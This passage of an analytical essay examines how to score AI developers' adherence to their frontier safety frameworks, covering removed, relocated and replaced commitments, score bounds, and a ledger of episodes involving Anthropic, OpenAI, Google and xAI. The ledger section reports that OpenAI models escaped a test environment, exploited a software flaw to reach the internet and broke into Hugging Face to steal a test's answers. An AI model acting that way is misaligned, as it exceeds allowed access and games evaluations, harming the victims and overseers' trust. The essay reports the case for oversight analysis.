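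Anthropic made its determination about Opus 4.6 only fourteen days before version 3.0. It wrote that confidently ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would have liked. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case about the risks of misaligned models, a duty that version 3.0 also removed. It would not by itself have required a pause, because Anthropic already had ASL-3 security.

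### Untested commitments as censored data

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a patient leaves a five-year study after two years. Statisticians call the patient's record censored because it shows that the patient was alive at two years but not what happened afterwards. The remaining patients still give a fair picture of the treatment if the others left because they moved house, but the treatment looks better than it is if the sickest patients left.

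Removing a commitment before its trigger censors its record in the same way. Suppose twenty commitments would come due over two years, and a developer would keep fifteen of them. The table shows what happens if it removes four beforehand and the scorer drops them:

| Commitments removed | Kept | Counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 20 | 75% |
| Four chosen at random (average result) | 12 | 16 | 75% |
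| Four that it would have broken | 15 | 16 | 94% |

The score rises in the last row even if the developer had a good reason for every removal, as long as commitments are more likely to disappear when they are about to become hard to keep.

Anthropic's record contains three possible examples of pre-emptive weakening. Fifty-two days before it released its first ASL-3 model, it recorded its decision to drop the promise to define ASL-4 in advance. Two weeks after reporting that the trigger for writing a case about misaligned models was becoming hard to rule out, it removed the duty to write one. When it removed the commitment to pause, its leaders thought the higher thresholds might be less than two years away.

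Three cases from one company cannot establish a general pattern, especially since critics look hardest at removals that happen near a trigger. A proper test would check whether removed commitments were closer to coming due than retained ones. Karnofsky's account suggests how such a pattern could arise without any attempt to improve a score, since Anthropic discovered how demanding the higher levels were when it began to prepare for them.

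Later events make the third example more important. On 10 November 2026, 259 days after the removal, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated AI research. GovAI notes that version 3.0 had defined this threshold the way Anthropic previously interpreted the higher of its two research thresholds. According to Karnofsky, people generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves at that level. If Anthropic had kept the old text, it might therefore have had to pause within nine months of the removal date.

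Anthropic might also not have reached the same conclusion on the same day. It revised the threshold twice after version 3.0, and it based its November statement on what it expected from future models. The consequences had changed too, since declaring the threshold crossed no longer risked stopping the company's development.

The scorer can show this uncertainty by printing a range beside the score. Suppose a developer kept nine of the ten commitments that came due (90%) and removed two others before their triggers occurred. If those two had also come due, it would have scored between 9 of 12 (75%) and 11 of 12 (92%). If a trigger occurs later, the scorer can also check the developer's conduct against the original text, which may narrow the range.

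A commitment that is still in the framework but has not come due does not need such a range. It stays out of this year's score and can still be tested next year.

### Commitments that move to another text

Some commitments leave a framework but survive elsewhere. Zhu counts two kinds of move as relocation, and they call for different treatment.

In the first kind, the commitment moves to another document that still binds the developer. In version 2.0, Anthropic promised to plan audits of its security programme, which it expected to include independent tests by expert attackers. Zhu found that by version 3.0 the security-audit commitments had moved to the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic did not connect the commitments to that framework in its account of the revision. Across the revisions that developers explained, readers could not clearly identify six of the eight relocations.

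The move may even have made these commitments easier to enforce, because SB 53 applies to that framework. A scorer should find them in the new document, compare the wording and keep them in the count. A tally that covers only the Responsible Scaling Policy will leave them out of the denominator even though they still bind Anthropic.

In the second kind, the commitment moves to a non-binding section. Under the old policy, ASL-4 security would have protected a model's weights from state-level attackers. In version 3.0, protection at roughly that level appears only among Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. This counts as a removal in an adherence score, however similar the wording, because Anthropic could ignore the recommendation without breaking a promise.

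### Commitments replaced by a different instrument

Anthropic presented its new risk reports and safety roadmap as improvements on parts of the old policy that had worked well. It must use the reports to assess the overall risk from its models and explain whether their benefits justify that risk. If a decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models already create similar risks, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

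Karnofsky expects the reports to be more honest than assessments under the old policy, because admitting a high risk no longer forces the company to stop. This is a reasonable argument for the new approach, but GovAI's researchers point out that a report admitting unacceptable risk while defending a release will not provoke the same reaction as a broken promise to pause.

A scorer can decide whether a new duty replaces an old one by comparing what each requires after the same event. If a model reached a danger level without adequate safeguards, the old policy required Anthropic to restrict it and, in some cases, to pause training. The new policy requires an explanation. A scorer should therefore record one removal and one addition, not one commitment that continued in a different form.

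The case about misaligned models is closer to a true replacement. Anthropic no longer has to write this case at the old threshold, but a risk report may contain much of the same analysis. If it does, a scorer could find that Anthropic still did what the original text required.

Replacing a conditional duty with a regular one can also raise the score. A promise to pause may add nothing to the count for years, while a quarterly report adds four items a year if the scorer counts each one. A developer that kept nine of ten commitments and then published four reports on time would raise its score from 90% to 93% (13 of 14). Counting the reports as one recurring commitment would limit the rise to 91% (10 of 11).

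### Goals that end when the developer meets them

A commitment can also end because the developer has done what it promised. Anthropic archives such cases for its safety roadmap. The roadmap's goals are not binding, so a scorer should report them separately from binding commitments.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves each goal's wording and original target date. One goal, set on 19 February 2026 with a target date of 1 January 2027, was to build a world-class internal team for attacking the company's own safeguards. Anthropic reported success on 6 October 2026 and removed the goal from the roadmap on 19 October. If its assessment is right, it met the goal 87 days early, and the removal should not count against it.

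The assessment is harder to check than the dates. Anthropic wanted its internal testing to outperform the combined efforts of hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find ways around the safeguards. An outsider would need the results of both to confirm that the internal testing had done better.

The wording of a goal can also make it easy to meet. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) records that on 2 April the company completed its goal of launching "moonshot" security research by selecting two projects and starting work on them. But in version 3.0 Anthropic also planned to "resource and complete" such projects once its models reached the automated research threshold, and starting two projects does not fulfil that plan.

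The archive holds goals that Anthropic has "completed or meaningfully modified". A scorer has to separate the completed goals, which count as kept, from the modified ones, which may have been weakened. Anthropic says it will try to avoid making goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". Outsiders can compare the old and new goals, but they can seldom check whether a goal was changed for that reason.

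The following rules cover the main ways in which a commitment can end:

| How it ended | What to record |
|---|---|
| The developer did what it promised by the stated date | Kept |
| The date passed and the developer had not done it | Broken |
| The developer postponed the date or lowered the goal beforehand | Weakened; score against both versions |
| A temporary measure ran for its full stated term | Kept |
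| The developer stopped a temporary measure early, after announcing the change | Removed; score up to that day |
| The developer stopped acting on a measure that was still in force | Broken |
| The developer withdrew a commitment that had no stated end | Removed; score up to that day |

### Temporary and experimental measures

Three steps that Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 show why it is important to state clearly when a commitment ends. Amodei described them as voluntary measures that Anthropic hoped "to formalize over time", so anyone compiling a tally has to state whether it includes promises made outside the framework.

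Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Because the commitment was to a minimum delay, it would count as kept, not removed, once that time had passed and training began. But to measure the delay, outsiders would need to know both the original and actual start dates, and they usually cannot see when a training run begins.

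This delay resembles the pause that Anthropic stopped promising in February, but it does not show whether the company met the old standard. The old policy tied the end of a pause to adequate safeguards, whereas the new delay could end on a set date. A scorer using the original text would need to know whether it required a pause and what security Anthropic had in place when training began.

Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Outsiders can see when releases resume, but "improve" could mean almost any amount of progress. If the company named a test and a required result, a scorer could tell whether it had met the condition or abandoned the pause.

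As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. Each new model is a separate test of this commitment. If Anthropic waits 14 days for three models and then announces that the experiment is over, it has kept the commitment three times and then removed it. If it uses a fourth model for this research after five days without first ending the experiment, it has broken the commitment.

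## How the choice changes measured adherence

As of December 2026, no published tally appears to score the same conduct against both an original text and the text in force. Wang and colleagues judged companies' conduct against a White House text that the companies could not rewrite. Zhu compared old wording with new but did not record what developers did under either. Nobody can therefore say how many points the choice of text adds to a real developer's score. The public record is still enough to calculate the range of scores that a revision makes possible and the totals for a handful of real episodes.

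### How far a revision could move a score

Suppose a developer revises its framework and then keeps everything in the new text. Let *n* be the number of commitments in the old text, and *w* the number that the revision weakened, removed or relocated. If all the old commitments came due, the developer's score against the old text lies between (*n* − *w*) ÷ *n* and 1. The proof takes two lines:

1. The other *n* − *w* commitments stayed the same or became stricter, so conduct that meets their new wording also meets the old.
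2. The developer may have met all, some or none of the old wording of the *w* loosened commitments, so it kept at least *n* − *w* of the old commitments and at most *n*.

The first line depends on Zhu's rule that a mixed change, which tightens one part of a commitment and loosens another, counts as a weakening. If it counted as a strengthening, a developer could meet the new wording without meeting the original version of the loosened part.

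The table shows the formula's results for the twelve revisions in Zhu's main count and for Anthropic's move from version 3.0 to 3.1, which Zhu traced separately. The highest possible score is 100% in every row.

| Revision | Old commitments (*n*) | Weakened, removed or relocated (*w*) | Lowest possible score against the old text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 69 | 56 | 19% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 41 | 30 | 27% |
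| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 17 | 11 | 35% |
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 73 | 47 | 36% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 33 | 17 | 48% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 48 | 24 | 50% |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 42 | 17 | 60% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 40 | 9 | 78% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 49 | 11 | 78% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 39 | 6 | 85% |
| Anthropic 3.0 to 3.1 | 60 | 4 | 93% |
| xAI, 10 to 20 February 2025 | 42 | 1 | 98% |
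| xAI, August to December 2025 | 43 | 1 | 98% |

The choice of text can hardly affect measured adherence after a small revision. But after a rewrite like Anthropic's version 3.0, a company could score perfectly against the new text and get almost any score against the old one.

These figures are bounds, not estimates. The 19% is the adherence rate of a hypothetical developer for which all 69 old commitments came due, and which then fell short of all 56 that it had loosened. It does not mean that Anthropic kept a fifth of its promises. Many of the real commitments never came due. In version 3.0, for example, Anthropic removed a promise to delete a model's weights if it could not secure them, and nothing public suggests that it ever faced that situation. Other commitments come due on a schedule, whatever a developer's systems can do. Naver's first framework set a goal of evaluating its AI systems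 every quarter, and sooner if their performance rose sixfold.

A developer may also loosen a commitment without changing what it does. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework listed what the company's monitoring of released models would draw on, while version 3.0 mentions only "post-market monitoring". If the company still uses everything on the old list, judging it by the old text does not lower its measured adherence.

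When only some commitments came due, the formula should count only those. If *m* came due and the developer had loosened *v* of them, the lowest possible score is (*m* − *v*) ÷ *m*. Suppose thirty of Anthropic's 69 commitments came due. The lowest possible score would be 13 of 30, or 43%, if the thirty included all thirteen that Anthropic had not loosened, and zero if Anthropic had loosened all thirty. The 19% is therefore the minimum only if all 69 came due.

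Zhu's categories give a rough idea of which changes matter most often. The largest group of material changes (86) concerned governance, such as how often a company reviews its framework. These duties usually come due regardless of test results. Another 60 changes concerned what a developer must do after a particular result, and those commitments come due only if that result occurs. But nobody has published a list of which commitments came due and when, so we can't yet turn the bounds into estimates.

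Any errors in the coding would also affect these figures. In a sample of fifty rows, two other language models classed 78% and 77% of the changes to existing commitments as weakenings, compared with 85% under Zhu's codes. If the share for Anthropic's version 3.0 also fell by seven percentage points, its weakened commitments would drop from 56 to about 52 and its lowest possible score would rise from 19% to 25%.

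Adding up the commitments loosened in successive revisions can make the lower bound on adherence too low. Between February 2025 and June 2026, xAI revised its framework three times and loosened 17, then 1, then 24 commitments. These add up to 42, the number of commitments in the February draft, so the formula gives a minimum score of 0% against that draft. The true minimum is probably higher, because xAI may have loosened some commitments twice, and others may not have existed in February. To find it, a coder would have to compare the February draft directly with the June text.

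### A ledger of eight episodes

The second calculation starts from what companies did. The table scores eight real episodes against the original text and the text in force, with the version in brackets. The original text is the version that applied before the amendment at issue. Where no amendment is at issue, both columns use the version in force. "Disputed" means the company and its critics disagree about what the text required or whether it applied, and "unknown" means outsiders lack the facts.

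| Episode | Original text | Text in force |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's late tests, 2024 | Broken (1.0) | Broken (1.0) |
| Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4, May 2025 | Disputed (1.0) | Kept (2.2) |
| Anthropic's insider controls for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Unknown (2.1) | Kept (2.2) |
| xAI's dishonesty limit and Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | Broken (August 2025) | Broken (August 2025) |
| OpenAI's misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Disputed (2) | Disputed (2) |
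| Google's risk assessment of Deep Think, February 2026 | Unknown (3.0) | Unknown (3.0) |
| OpenAI's duty to halt at the Critical level, summer 2026 | Unknown (Beta) | Disputed (2) |
| Anthropic's commitment to pause, November 2026 | Unknown (2.2) | Removed (3.4) |

The two "kept" verdicts are generous. The evidence for the insider controls verdict is Anthropic's own security report. For ASL-4, Anthropic had replaced the promise with weaker duties, and nobody has shown that it failed to meet them.

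The entry for OpenAI's duty to halt combines two events. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model had escaped from a closed test environment that month. The models reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*, asked whether this amounted to Critical capability, which would have required OpenAI to halt the models' development.

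Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework supported that conclusion. But he also saw room for dispute, because one way to reach Critical requires a model to exploit flaws "of all severity levels", and the breach may not have involved the most severe kind. The other way, planning and carrying out a new kind of attack from a general goal, has no severity condition.

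OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question, but in September it described Astra as the first model it was designating as Critical, which implies that it had not placed the July models at that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the unreleased model in the breach was not Astra, so a scorer can't treat Astra's designation as a late admission about that model.

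The second event was OpenAI's finding in August that Astra might have Critical capability, which it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). The pause is evidence of restraint, but it does not show whether OpenAI halted everything the text required.

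The duty is also easier to meet than it sounds, because OpenAI must halt only until it has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on version 2, noted that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. On a literal reading, OpenAI could end the halt by writing down the missing standard, before building any of the safeguards.

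### What the ledger adds up to

A scorer gets the lowest possible score by counting every disputed or unknown commitment as broken, and the highest by counting them all as kept. If one of these commitments never came due, the score falls between the two.

| Standard | Kept | Broken | Disputed or unknown | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in force, seven episodes | 2 | 2 | 3 | 29% to 71% |
| Original text, the same seven | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0% to 71% |
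| Original text, with the commitment to pause | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0% to 75% |

For the seven episodes that both columns cover, the choice of text lowers the bottom of the range by 29 percentage points and leaves the top unchanged. Missing facts and disputed wording have a larger effect, leaving a gap of 43 points between the lowest and highest scores even with the text in force. In this ledger, a few disclosures from the companies would narrow the range more than any choice of version.

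The episodes are not a representative sample, so the percentages don't measure how often AI developers keep their commitments. Most episodes are included because a critic, a journalist or the company itself drew attention to a problem. Commitments kept without controversy rarely get coverage. For example, including xAI's later release of Grok 4.1 Thinking, which apparently scored just under the dishonesty limit, would have added a "kept" to both columns.

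The size of the gap depends heavily on this selection. If the four developers had also kept twenty routine commitments under both texts, measured adherence would range from 81% to 93% against the text in force and from 74% to 93% against the original text. The same two amendments would then raise the bottom of the range by 7 points instead of 29.

Both of those amendments were Anthropic's. Excluding the commitment to pause, Anthropic's score in the ledger is 2 of 3 (67%) against the text in force and between 0 of 3 and 2 of 3 against the original text. The ranges for OpenAI, Google and xAI are the same against either text. This difference partly reflects Anthropic's openness, since it published a redline of the insider amendment, while a scorer has to find xAI's amendments unaided.

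Scorers could reasonably disagree on a few of the verdicts. If a scorer treated the ASL-4 promise as removed instead of replaced, that promise would not be counted under the text in force, and measured adherence would range from 17% to 67%.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had tried to clarify its framework with a statement in the GPT-5.3-Codex safety report that limited the extra safeguards to models with long-range autonomy. OpenAI did not amend the framework itself, but a scorer who accepted the statement as part of the text in force would have to treat it as a change made on the day of release. The commitment would then probably not have come due under the clarified text, though the dispute about the unclarified text would continue. The range of adherence measured against the text in force would narrow slightly, to between 33% and 67%.

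OpenAI's reading also applies to later models. The models that broke into Hugging Face reportedly worked independently for days. Johnson argued that if long-range autonomy triggers the safeguards, OpenAI should have had them in place by July. A scorer who adopts OpenAI's reading for February also has to apply it in July, when it is less favourable to the company.

### New commitments dilute old breaches

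Adding commitments can raise a developer's score even if it treats the old ones no differently. Meta's April 2026 revision is the largest example. Version 1.1 of its framework contained 49 commitments, and Zhu found 57 new ones in version 2.

Suppose all 49 old commitments survived in some form, every commitment came due, and Meta broke five of the old ones and kept all the new ones. Meta would score 44 of 49, or 90%, on the old commitments alone, and 101 of 106, or 95%, on the full text. Each breach would lower the full-text score by about half as much.

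Zhu counts plain descriptions of current practice as commitments, so a developer can add commitments it is almost certain to keep by describing more of what it already does. Meta's additions can still be useful. The Future of Life Institute credited the company with a more detailed account of how it identifies risks and models threats, and a longer framework gives outsiders more to check.

Commitments added later do not affect the score against the original text, but they can raise the score against the text in force and so widen the gap between the two. For example, a developer with twenty commitments that breaks two and meets four others only in weakened form scores 14 of 20 (70%) against the original text and 18 of 20 (90%) against the text in force. If it then adds twenty easy commitments and keeps them, the second score rises to 38 of 40 (95%), and the gap grows from 20 points to 25.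 Comparing the scores only on commitments that came due under both texts, and reporting additions on a separate line, avoids this.

### Splitting a commitment changes its weight

A scorer who divides one promise into three triples the penalty for breaking it. In the White House tally, for example, Wang and colleagues divided eight commitments unevenly into 30 indicators, with seven for public reporting and two for encouraging outsiders to report security flaws.

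A company that did everything except public reporting would score 23 of 30, or 77%. One that did everything except encourage reports of security flaws would score 28 of 30, or 93%. If the eight commitments counted equally, both would score 88%. The uneven split is reasonable in that the team followed the wording of the commitments, some of which list more actions than others. But the number of actions listed is a poor guide to a commitment's importance. Protecting a model's weights from theft, for example, has three indicators, while public reporting has seven.

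Splitting an entry can lower a score under both texts. The ledger counts the four shortfalls that Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 as one entry. Counting each as a separate breach would bring the total to ten entries and lower the range against the text in force from 29%–71% to 20%–50%, which would penalize Anthropic for reporting its problems in detail.

Splitting one promise into several entries can also widen the gap between the scores against the two texts. Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 arguably covered the level's dangerous capabilities, its warning-sign evaluations and its safeguards. If it were counted as three entries instead of one, each scored as before, the lowest score would be 4 of 9 (44%) against the text in force and still 0% against the original. The gap between the lowest scores would grow from 29 points to 44, even though Anthropic's conduct was the same. A scorer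 should therefore decide how to divide the promises before looking at conduct, and use the same division for both texts wherever the wording allows.

### How rankings can reverse

A developer that promises little has little to weaken. Scoring against the original text can therefore move it above a developer that promised much more. Suppose Developer A has a long, specific framework that it has recently loosened, and Developer B has a short, vague one that it has never revised:

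| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments that came due | 50 | 20 |
| Too vague to judge | 0 | 10 |
| Kept under the text in force | 48 of 50 (96%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Of these, kept only in weakened form | 10 | 0 |
| Kept under the original text | 38 of 50 (76%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |

Developer A's measured adherence is 6 points higher than Developer B's against the text in force, but 14 points lower against the original text. Developer A still met 38 of its original commitments, more than four times as many as Developer B.

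For example, Developer A promised outside testers six weeks with each model, then cut the promise to four weeks and gave them four. Developer B promised "appropriate" outside testing and gave testers one week. A scorer using the original commitments takes a point from Developer A but none from Developer B, because nobody can say what "appropriate" required and the scorer leaves that commitment out.

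The same effect could occur with real frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. A developer can keep a promise to consider a pause by holding a meeting about it. It also has little reason to weaken such a promise, since "may consider" is already on the third of four rungs in Zhu's ladder of obligation.

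The formula for possible scores has this bias too. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA each have only one labelled version in Zhu's collection, so their *w* is zero and a perfect score against the current text is also a perfect score against the original. Cohere therefore has a minimum of 100%, although its framework received the lowest quality grade of the twelve (8%). Anthropic, which received the highest grade (34%), has a minimum of 19% after version 3.0. Neither minimum measures how the company behaved. Cohere's 100% assumes that it kept everything in its framework, which no published tally has checked.

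Some companies can't be compared because they have no framework to score. Of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in 2026, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had none. Mistral came last in the institute's index, but it would be missing from a table of adherence scores, while Anthropic, which came first, could appear near the bottom.
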